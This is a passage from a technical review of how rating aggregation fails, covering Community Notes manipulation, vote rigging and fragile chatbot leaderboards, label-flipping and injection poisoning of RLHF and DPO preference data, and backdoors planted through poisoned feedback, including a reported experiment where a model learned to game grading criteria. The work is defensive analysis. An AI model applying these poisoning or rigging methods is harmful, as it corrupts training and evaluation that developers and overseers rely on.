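where μ is the general level of ratings, *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's generosity and *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness. The numbers *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political leaning. If only one side likes a note, the product *f*<sub>u</sub>*f*<sub>n</sub> accounts for most of its support. If both sides like it, *i*<sub>n</sub> rises, and X can publish the note once *i*<sub>n</sub> reaches 0.40 and it passes some further checks.

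This model estimates each rater's viewpoint instead of their accuracy, so a malicious group has to fake a diversity of viewpoints. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) shows that this is possible because a rater's estimated viewpoint depends entirely on their past ratings. Accounts whose rating histories imply different viewpoints can all support the same note, and the model will score this as agreement across political lines.

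In simulations on X's public data from January 2025, fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness over the threshold. The share was 7.0% when the accounts stayed within the range of viewpoints that simulated attackers had reached. Most of these notes were already fairly near the median. At most 1% of notes in the lowest quarter could cross the threshold, and none of those that the system would classify as unhelpful could.

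The analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's helpfulness score. With the raters' viewpoints held fixed, the model in effect fits a straight line to ratings plotted against viewpoint, and the note's score is the line's height at the neutral centre. If all the existing raters are on one side and like the note, a low rating from someone further out on that side tilts the line so that it is higher at the centre.

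These figures describe the core model without X's other safeguards, which include checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. X's staff, who collaborated on the study, have since added a safeguard that recomputes each note's score using only ratings X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

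The core model also requires notes to have enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the model's penalty on high scores has the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with ten ratings therefore needs an average adjusted rating of 0.76 to reach the 0.40 threshold, while a note with 100 needs 0.44. This makes low-effort coordinated support less effective, but it also delays good notes. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, some 530,000 unpublished notes passed every other check, and about a third of them had high enough averages but too few ratings.

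### Suppressing helpful notes

Malicious raters can also keep good notes from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When bad raters made up about 12% of raters and marked down every note they considered worth publishing, only unhelpful notes were published. When bad raters marked down only helpful notes of one political leaning, they had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and notes of the other leaning were unaffected.

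The more selective attack needed more raters, but this only appears to reverse the crowdsourcing result, because both groups were honest most of the time. Under the simulation's settings, about 38% of notes were good enough to publish, so the first group lied on about 38% of notes and the second on about 19%. Honest answers also have different effects in the two systems. In a Dawid–Skene model, they increase the weight of a rater's later lies. After adjusting for viewpoint, the core of Community Notes gives all raters equal weight in a note's helpfulness score, so honest answers only help a rater avoid removal.

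A filter removes raters whose ratings match the system's final decisions less than two thirds of the time. It caught most of the indiscriminate bad raters when they made up less than about 10% of the pool. At around 12%, they influenced the decisions enough to pass the filter.

The exact thresholds are uncertain because the 12% figure comes from one simulated dataset per setting. The share of bad raters needed for selective suppression ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarized the raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Even without bad raters, the simulated system failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes.

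*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving raters unequal weights. It replaces the helpfulness term with ρ<sub>u</sub>*i*<sub>n</sub>, where ρ<sub>u</sub> measures how closely a rater's judgements follow the estimated quality of notes after adjusting for viewpoint. ρ<sub>u</sub> is the same kind of multiplier as γ in a scaled model, and a rater's influence on a note's score is proportional to it. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy on high-traffic notes. In simulated coordinated attacks on notes of opposing ideology, the targeted notes' scores also shifted substantially less than under the existing model.

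Their theoretical explanation of this protection covers naive attacks. A rater who judged ordinary notes well and lied about a few would earn a high ρ, and those lies would carry more weight than in the current system. The proposal could therefore make Community Notes more robust to careless or crude raters while introducing this weakness of the Dawid–Skene model.

### Leaderboards that estimate rater ability

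Chatbot leaderboards rank models by votes on pairs of answers, so their data are much closer to the comparisons used in training. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fit a scaled model to such votes and propose that leaderboards warn or exclude raters whose estimated ability is negative or below a threshold. When they perturbed the raters' votes in four ways, their method could identify the abnormal raters. It also cut the scores' inconsistency to 30% of that under the usual Elo method, which updates scores after each vote.

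Someone promoting a single chatbot would be harder to identify. If a leaderboard shows 20 chatbots equally often in random pairs, each chatbot appears in 10% of the comparisons. A rater who always votes for one chatbot, and otherwise votes honestly, lies only when that chatbot deserves to lose. If it deserves to lose half of its comparisons, the rater lies on 5% of all comparisons, the same share as in the Dawid–Skene example.

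Unless many of those lies fall on pairs with large gaps, the estimated ability would stay high and a threshold would not exclude the rater. Liu, Li and colleagues also suggest that leaderboards could reward raters in proportion to their estimated ability, which might give this rater a larger reward than an honest one who makes more mistakes.

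## How few changed preferences can move a ranking or a trained model

Most chatbot leaderboards and most preference training don't estimate rater reliability. They pool everyone's labels and fit a single set of scores with the plain Bradley–Terry model. A joint model is worth its extra complexity only if it is more robust than this pooled fit, which can be very sensitive to a few labels. On one leaderboard, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked chatbot.

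### Finding the votes that decide a ranking

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, got this result from public votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. They used the influence function to pick out likely candidates for removal, because trying every pair of votes would have meant refitting the model 1.65 billion times, and trying every set of three about 32 trillion times.

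Give every vote a weight of 1, so that dropping a vote means setting its weight to 0. The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so there is a formula for how fast the scores *s* change with the weight *w*<sub>n</sub> of vote *n*:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial w_n}=H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-p_n),\qquad H=\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)\,x_m x_m^{\top}$$

Here *x*<sub>n</sub> has a 1 for the first chatbot, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. *y*<sub>n</sub> is 1 if the first chatbot won and 0 if it lost, and *p*<sub>n</sub> is the model's predicted chance that it wins. The matrix *H* measures how tightly the votes together constrain the scores.

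The test sorts the votes by their effect on the gap between two chatbots, removes the most influential few and refits the model without them. The refit is necessary because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and it ensures that every reported change of rank is real. The test can still miss changes, because several votes may matter together even if none stands out alone. Passing it therefore doesn't prove that a leaderboard is robust. Checking the top place and the top five on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

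| Data | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model votes | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language-model votes | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Lower places on Chatbot Arena were just as easy to change. Dropping three votes changed which models were in the top five, and dropping one vote changed which were in the top ten.

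The two votes that decided first place look like gross errors. In each, a leading version of GPT-4 lost to a chatbot ranked 43rd or lower. One visitor asked how to package Python classes for installation and preferred a short answer that broke off early. The other, a student, wanted challenging C++ projects for a CV and preferred a list of mostly general AI projects. GPT-5.1, asked to compare the answers, favoured GPT-4's both times. The second vote may still have been a matter of taste, since a student who hopes to work in AI could reasonably prefer the AI projects.

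### Why two votes were enough

Gross errors have only a limited effect on pooled scores. In the formula, a loss lowers a chatbot's score in proportion to *p*, its predicted chance of winning, which is 0.5 against an equal opponent and close to 1 against a very weak one. If the opponents' scores are held fixed, removing the most surprising loss therefore moves the score at most twice as far as removing a loss to an equal opponent.

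The leader changed mainly because its lead was tiny. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 votes and *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.2, so their total information is 200. Removing two losses with *p* = 0.95 raises the chatbot's score by about 2 × 0.95/200 = 0.0095. The score's standard error is 1/√200 = 0.071, more than seven times as large, so removing two votes can reverse a lead only when the lead is far smaller than the standard error.

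Random deletion can also change the leader. Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader changed in 23 of them. Deleting 1% of the data at random typically shifts an estimate by a tenth of its standard error. By a rough calculation, a 23% chance of a change then implies a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors, which is effectively a tie.

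The top chatbot was harder to displace when the gap between it and the next chatbot was larger. After the researchers removed every vote on the second-placed chatbot, it took 38 further deletions to change which chatbot ranked first. After they removed the chatbots in second to fifth place, it took 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, where chatbots with overlapping intervals can share a place. Changing which chatbots held first place in these ranks took 29 votes.

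The basketball example shows that a ranking can be this fragile without any bad raters. Game results don't depend on raters' judgments, yet 17 of the 109,892 results determined which team ranked first.

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its questions and its expert raters, mostly graduate students, explain this. The raters probably matter less than the questions and the choice of chatbots, because MT-bench was also robust when language models judged the answers. Switching from human to language-model votes changed the required share by a factor of about five on Chatbot Arena and less than two on MT-bench. With either kind of judge, the share was more than 90 times as high on MT-bench as on Chatbot Arena. MT-bench also ranks only six chatbots, so close rivals may be less common there.

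### Rigging a leaderboard with new votes

An attacker usually can't delete other people's votes but may be able to add some. Chatbot Arena hides the chatbots' names until after the vote to prevent favouritism. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple word counts can identify a chosen chatbot's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations, 696 dishonest votes raised the second-placed chatbot to first, and 557 pushed the leader to second.

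The attacker also has to wait for the target to appear, so those 696 votes required about 45,000 comparisons, most of which the attacker would skip. If each account could make 100 comparisons a day, the attack would take 450 account-days. When the study appeared, Chatbot Arena already had rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins. Its operators knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

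*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a target chatbot's rank that avoids most of the wait for it to appear in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other chatbots can also change the target's rank. For example, if the target is just behind a rival, any vote against the rival helps. In simulations that started from about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred dishonest votes improved a chatbot's rank. An attacker who voted only when the target appeared could need more than 10,000 comparisons to gain one place.

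### Flipping labels and injecting pairs

The same kinds of interference can affect the comparisons developers use for training. A label-flipping attack reverses some recorded choices, which any rater can do. An injection attack adds new comparisons, so the attacker must also supply the questions and answers. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, argue that a malicious rater who can change only the labels is the most realistic threat.

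Both kinds of attack worked in early experiments. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned feedback can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected new preference pairs in 2024, and Pathmanathan and colleagues studied both flipping and injection the same year. More recently, researchers have tried to calculate how many labels an attacker needs.

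An attacker can change a result with fewer flipped labels than added votes. Suppose 1,000 raters compare the same two answers and 880 prefer A. To create a tie, the attacker can flip 380 labels or add 760 votes for B. To make 88% prefer B, the attacker can flip 760 labels but would have to add 6,333 votes, because each added vote also increases the total. With twice as many honest labels split the same way, the attacker would need twice as many changes in each case.

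Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse injection when the attacker can also design the new answers. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. Let *x* be the gap that the attacker's target reward would give to an injected pair. The pair's useful pull towards the target is then proportional to

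$$\frac{x}{1+e^{x}}$$

which peaks at 0.278 when *x* is about 1.28. A pair with a very large gap adds little because the target reward already predicts its label almost perfectly. A pair with almost no gap adds little because the answers hardly differ in the features that matter. In the example above, pairs of the best size would cut the number of additions from 6,333 to about 5,400.

The general result from Nika and colleagues is that injecting a number of pairs proportional to the size of the existing dataset is enough to reach the target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites this as showing that an attacker needs that many pairs, but the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number needed. The only lower bound that Nika and colleagues prove for an existing dataset concerns DPO, and it falls by one for every honest comparison already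 in the dataset. For a large dataset, it can drop below zero and rule out nothing. Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists attack better than reward-model training when the target is far from the starting model, but this conclusion relies on the same lower bound.

### The smallest number of flips

For label flipping, Yang and colleagues start from a useful cancellation in DPO. They assume a log-linear model, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalizing term. Let *v* be the features of the recorded winner minus those of the loser, and let *z* be the gap that DPO currently gives the pair. The gradient of the loss on this comparison, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is −β(1 − σ(*z*))*v*. If the attacker flips the label, it becomes βσ(*z*)*v*. The change is

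$$\beta\sigma(z)\,v+\beta\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,v=\beta v$$

The terms in *z* cancel, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. It also doesn't matter how confident the model was about the original label. To reach a chosen target exactly, the attacker must find a set of labels whose shifts add up to the opposite of *g*, the gradient of the clean loss at the target. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so *v* has length at most 2 and

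$$\text{number of flips}\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. The clean gradient is a sum over all the comparisons, so repeating every comparison once would roughly double both the gradient and the minimum number of flips. The bound therefore depends more on the share of labels flipped than on the absolute number, as in the example with 1,000 raters.

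The bound doesn't guarantee that 50 flips would work, because the attacker can choose only from comparisons already in the dataset, and there may be no combination of them that produces the right shift. Finding the smallest set that does is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues tested two search algorithms on synthetic data and on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and found that the algorithms' success depended heavily on how the comparisons' feature differences were arranged.

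When a dataset has more comparisons than the reward model has features, an attacker may have many sets of flips to choose from. Consider a reward model with one feature, the length of an answer. For a fixed set of comparisons, the labels affect the fit only through the sum, over all comparisons, of the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's. Flipping two comparisons with a length difference of 5 changes this sum as much as flipping ten with a difference of 1, so the attacker can get the same reward model with a fifth of the flips.

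Kusaka and colleagues use this redundancy to reduce the number of label flips that existing attacks need. They began with an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a language model write longer answers. Their method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, and 8% to 13% fewer on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. It did not reduce the number of flips on a third dataset of only 3,820 comparisons, where the models had about as many features as comparisons, or more.

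The method achieved some of its reduction in flips by weakening the attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, it cut the number of flips by 30%, but the average increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. The theory guarantees an identical result only if the features stay fixed and the attacker can change labels by fractions. In the experiments, training changed the whole network, and the attacker had to either flip each label or leave it alone.

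Even the reduced attack required about 5,600 labels, 30% fewer than the 8,040 that make up 5% of HH-RLHF. If raters gave 184 labels each, the average in MultiPref, this would be all the labels from about 30 raters. The attack needs far more labels than the two votes on Chatbot Arena because it has to change a model's general behaviour instead of breaking a near-tie.

Defences are still at an early stage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes removing or downweighting the pairs whose reversal would shift training most, without using rater identities. Another option is to do without preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with rule-checked rewards gives an attacker no outside preferences to corrupt. This suits mathematics problems with checkable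 answers, but no such rule can determine whether a gold necklace is a better gift than a silver one.

### When dilution makes poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data made the same poisoned data more dangerous. Studies of poisoning usually report the contamination rate, on the assumption that more clean data makes the poison less dangerous. The *Homeopathic Learning* experiments fine-tuned models on example answers to imitate, not on preference comparisons.

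In one experiment, researchers told a language model to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, which reduced the contaminated share of the data from 100% to 4.8%. A model trained on this mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

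The extra training time does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 examples and varied the mixture, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned data and fell to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

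They explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is *a* when the prompt contains the number task, plus *b* when it mentions Michael. Every poisoned example has both features, so the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*, and training tends to attribute the German to the number task. The test prompts mention Michael but contain other tasks, such as writing a short story, so only *b* applies and the model answers in English. The clean examples contain the number task without any German, which pushes *a* towards zero, so *b* has to account for the German in the poisoned examples.

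The same pattern appeared with a more harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks under a prompt telling it to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 15.7% when they made up only 20% of the data.

The effect needs a trigger that is absent from the clean data, and these experiments don't show that it occurs with comparisons. But the overall contamination rate in preference data can also be misleading for a simpler reason. In a log-linear model, a comparison provides no direct evidence about a feature that neither answer contains. If 60 of 100,000 comparisons mention a certain product and an attacker controls 50 of those 60, the contamination rate is 0.05% overall but 83% among the comparisons that mention the product. Adding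 another 100,000 honest comparisons about other subjects would halve the overall rate but leave the rate for that product at 83%.

This also helps explain why small attacks can succeed even though the numbers in the theory are large. An attacker has far fewer honest labels to outweigh when targeting a rare phrase or a near-tie than when trying to reverse a preference that thousands of honest labels support.

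### What rater identities could add

These studies provide little direct evidence about joint models, because most of them do not identify raters. The Chatbot Arena records used in the data-dropping test list the chatbots and the votes but not who cast them. The analyses of DPO also treat the labels as one pool.

Rater identities would help most against a concentrated attack. If 44 raters produced all 8,040 flipped labels in HH-RLHF, at 184 labels each, their choices would repeatedly contradict the learned scores. A scaled model could then give them negative reliability, if other raters had judged similar comparisons. A developer could also limit how many labels each rater contributes, which doesn't require estimating reliability.

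The data-dropping test could also use rater identities to find the few raters on whom a ranking depends. The same formula would work because, to a first approximation, the effect of removing a rater is the sum of the effects of removing each of their votes. This would be especially useful for a joint model, which can concentrate influence in a few trusted raters. Even if changing a ranking requires removing many votes, those votes might come from only two or three people.

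A joint model would help much less against an attack spread evenly across raters. Suppose every rater is right 80% of the time and an attacker with database access flips a random 5% of each rater's labels. Everyone's measured accuracy falls to 77%, and every Dawid–Skene weight falls from 1.39 to 1.21. Because the weights are still equal, the weighted vote gives the same answers as a simple majority. Raters who lie only on chosen comparisons are also hard to detect, as the crowdsourcing attacks showed.

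Injected pairs also help the attacker because other raters may never have judged them. In a Dawid–Skene model where both options are equally likely beforehand, a comparison with only one label always keeps that label, as long as the rater's estimated accuracy is above one half. A reward model could in principle reveal that the label conflicts with similar comparisons, but there may be none for a pair built around a new trigger.

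Knowing which visitor cast each vote would probably not have prevented the change at the top of Chatbot Arena either. If a visitor votes only once, the estimate of that visitor's reliability comes almost entirely from the prior. If a visitor votes often and well, a scaled model gives that visitor's occasional gross error more weight than a pooled model would. When two chatbots are less than a tenth of a standard error apart, almost any change in the weights could reorder them, including the change from a pooled model to a joint one.

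## When a subgroup's disagreement is read as unreliability

The joint models described so far assume that each comparison has one true answer, or one true gap, for everybody. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume a "latent true preference" for every comparison, though they describe it as a statistical summary of diverse labels that need not be the only correct answer. Under either description, the method lowers its estimate of a rater's reliability when the rater departs from that summary, whether out of carelessness or because they want something different from a chatbot.

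The assumption of independent errors fails here too. Members of a subgroup depart from the consensus on the same comparisons, for the same reasons.

### How a minority loses weight

Suppose two groups of raters agree on 80% of all comparisons and prefer opposite answers on the rest. Majority raters report their group's preference 98% of the time, and minority raters report theirs every time. If each comparison has many labels, mostly from the majority, a Dawid–Skene fit that starts from the majority vote converges to the majority group's preferences. It estimates the majority raters' accuracy at 98% and the minority raters' at 80%, although the minority raters made no mistakes.

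A majority rater's vote now has a weight of log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, and a minority rater's has a weight of log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. Suppose another comparison has three labels, two for B from minority raters and one for A from a majority rater. The two votes for B add up to 2.77, which is less than 3.89, so the model assigns A a probability of 75%, whereas plain voting would have picked B.

If 30% of raters belong to the minority and three random raters judge each comparison, minority raters outnumber the others on 21.6% of comparisons, so plain voting would adopt their preference on about that share of disputed comparisons. With the weights above, their preference wins only when all three raters come from the minority, which happens 2.7% of the time.

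This is a reasonable way to estimate what the majority group prefers, though the model discounts the minority too little even for that purpose. Two minority raters who agree tell us hardly more about the majority's taste than one does. When they choose B and a majority rater chooses A, the majority group prefers A about 92% of the time, not 75% as the model estimates. The harm comes when a developer treats the majority group's preferences as everyone's.

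"Majority" here means a majority of labels, not of people, so if a few raters supply most of the labels, their preferences become the standard for judging everyone else.

A scaled model can penalize a minority much more heavily than a flip model can. The earlier rater got 88 of 100 comparisons right at a gap of 2. An equally consistent rater might belong to a group that reverses the majority's preference on 20 of the 100. If every gap is 2, this second rater matches the consensus about 73 times, and γ is 0.49 instead of 1.00. If both groups feel strongly about the disputed comparisons, so that the gap there is 5 in opposite directions, γ falls to 0.06, and the model treats a consistent rater almost as a random one. In a flip model, the same increase in the gap lowers *q* only from 0.80 to 0.69. Jha's results for MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts suggest that large gaps in opposite directions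 may be common.

### Disagreement counted as support

A group that disagrees with the majority on most comparisons fares even worse in a model that allows negative reliability. Suppose every comparison pairs a detailed answer with a brief one. Seven raters prefer detail, three prefer brevity, and each follows their own preference 90% of the time. Detailed answers receive 66% of the labels, but a scaled model inverts the three dissenters' labels and estimates a 90% chance that a reliable rater prefers the detailed answer.

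Each additional rater who prefers brevity then makes the model more certain that detailed answers are better, as long as such raters remain a minority. The Dawid–Skene model has the same defect because it also inverts these raters' judgments. Shejole and colleagues call a rater with a reliability of −1 "adversarial", but that term is only accurate for raters who give wrong answers on purpose, and some of these raters may just prefer short answers.

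Few groups disagree about everything, but a group can disagree about nearly every item in a dataset on a narrow or divisive subject. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) reports that in one dataset with high disagreement, the worst-served 10% of raters always disagreed with the single label derived from the model's predictions. A model that allowed negative reliability would probably invert such raters' ratings if it inferred the same labels.

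### Taste, inattention and judgements of harm

How often disagreement reflects taste depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues examined split comparisons by hand and found that answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of cases from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2. An unclear request contributed in 20% and 22%, and an error in one of the answers in 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes. Standard reward models preferred one answer about as decisively on split comparisons as on those where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label. The modest average reliability that Huang and colleagues estimated for MultiPref's raters may therefore reflect differences in taste as much as carelessness.

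Demographic groups account for only a small part of such differences. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (harmless) to 100. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included, while features of the requests explained 27%. Still, safety models adapted to individual raters predicted their ratings better than unadapted ones, so the individual differences are at least partly systematic. A developer who looked for subgroups only by demographics would miss most of them.

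Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used these ratings to test what happens when a developer removes raters who seem unreliable. They divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency, without comparing the rater with a consensus.

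Their abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label on 18.6% of requests and shifts the average rating by over 13 points. The details in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority label. This flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 labels when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the abstract's 18.6% apparently combines them. The reported shift in the average rating is the 13.2-point difference between the two halves' averages, and dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

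An 11% change in safety labels is still substantial, and it makes the labels stricter. Raters' inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm rating, so filtering removes the more permissive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. But their measure also penalizes raters who judge each request on its details. A rater who scores every request about self-harm near 100 looks more consistent than one who scores requests for safety advice differently from requests for methods. The filter may therefore be partly removing a different way of judging harm. They acknowledge that whether filtering leads to better reward models is still an open question.

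Some disagreements don't reflect a real preference. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by some 1,500 people, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues studied 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. A model that treated each of these scores as a minority viewpoint would be fitting noise.

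### Raters who look reliable because they share a bias

The same assumptions that lead a model to underestimate a minority's reliability can lead it to overestimate the reliability of raters who share each other's mistakes. In the earlier example of three raters, two looked perfect because they always agreed, although they were right on only six comparisons in ten. Panels of language models are prone to this problem.

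Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of language models provides. Nine models from seven families judged the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. If φ is the average correlation between two raters' errors, *n* raters are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\varphi}$$

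independent ones. With φ = 0.391, nine models were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391 = 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone and about 94% for independent raters of the same accuracy. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent errors would imply 99.99%. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene model and accuracy weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers. The corresponding effective number of independent raters was between 4.0 and 5.8 for humans, so people share errors too, but less. Since "correct" meant the answer most people gave, some of the models' shared errors may come from consistently reading ambiguous sentences differently from most people.

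Repeated votes from one model add even less information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels built from a single Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes carry as much information as 1.05 independent votes. Mixing model families did not restore independence when the models shared a prompt.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists. They describe a rater who prefers the longer of two answers and checkers who approve the choice because they also like length. As an illustration, suppose the first label has a 0.7 probability of being right, a 0.2 probability of being wrong with no shared bias, and a 0.1 probability of being wrong because of a bias that also affects the checkers. Checkers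 approve a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, but they approve a wrong label 80% of the time when they share the bias behind it.

A method that ignores the bias gives the label a 97% probability of being right after two approvals and 99.96% after five. A method that allows for the bias gives 86% after two and can never exceed 87.5%, because further approvals are equally likely whether the label is right or the checkers are biased. Only a source that doesn't share the bias can distinguish between those two possibilities.

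Another approach is to estimate the bias from the pattern of agreement among raters. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the ratings of a panel of language models into several hidden factors, one of which is quality, and reduces errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. The ratings alone don't show which factor is quality, so in one version of the method, the default rule picks the factor that accounts for most of the variation the raters share. If length affects every rater's scores more than accuracy does, the rule could pick length instead of quality. Researchers can replace the rule by collecting a small set of human ratings.

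### Questions with a right answer

A single consensus is still the right model for some comparisons. Raters who choose the answer naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's current president are mistaken, and a chatbot should not represent their answer as a minority view. On questions of fact, estimated reliability often works as intended. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023) cites studies in which these estimates correlated strongly with raters' actual proficiency and the resulting labels were usually more accurate than a majority vote.

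A model that reproduces each rater's choices instead of estimating a single answer could also preserve mistakes that most raters make. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* argues that raters often lack the knowledge to judge an answer, so reward models learn to value length and agreement with the user over factual correctness. The paper adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. The resulting models gave more weight to factuality.

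A developer can't expect to divide a large dataset cleanly into disagreements about fact and disagreements about taste, because one pair of answers can differ in accuracy, length and tone at once. When three members of Zhang and colleagues' team independently sorted comparisons that had split the raters by the cause of the disagreement, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

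### Subtracting known biases

One reply to the problem is to give each rater a bias as well as a reliability. FactorBT, which Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, introduced, assumes that a rater sometimes judges the items and sometimes reacts to irrelevant features:

$$P(k\text{ chooses A over B})=q_k\,\sigma(s_A-s_B)+(1-q_k)\,\sigma(r_k\cdot x_{AB})$$

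Here *x*<sub>AB</sub> lists the irrelevant features, such as which item is on the left, and *r*<sub>k</sub> measures how the rater reacts to them. If a rater favours the left-hand item, Crowd-BT can only treat that rater as partly random.

Bugakova and colleagues expanded the reading-difficulty data with simulated raters who always chose the first passage, until there were as many simulated raters as real ones. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. In another test, raters compared pages of search results from Google and Yandex on a crowdsourcing platform that Yandex owned. Half of the added spammers favoured the left-hand page and half favoured Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT still identified the better system, but Crowd-BT looked more stable, although it has no bias terms.

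FactorBT's main drawback is that the developer must decide in advance which features are irrelevant. This is easy for screen position but harder for length, because liking long answers may be a bias in one rater and a considered preference in another. If the developer lists length as irrelevant, the model removes both the bias and the preference from the scores.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes BARP, a model that gives each rater a bias for or against a group of items. The developer has to define the groups but need not say which of them raters treat unfairly. In the form that Shejole and colleagues give,

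$$P(k\text{ chooses A over B})=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\theta_k(\delta_A-\delta_B)\big)$$

where δ is 1 for items in the group and 0 for others. Let the group be detailed answers. If a detailed answer scores 1 point more than a brief one, a rater with θ = −2 chooses it 27% of the time instead of 73%. When both answers are detailed, the bias cancels and the rater's judgement counts in full. This is a clear improvement on a scaled model, which would discount all of this rater's labels.

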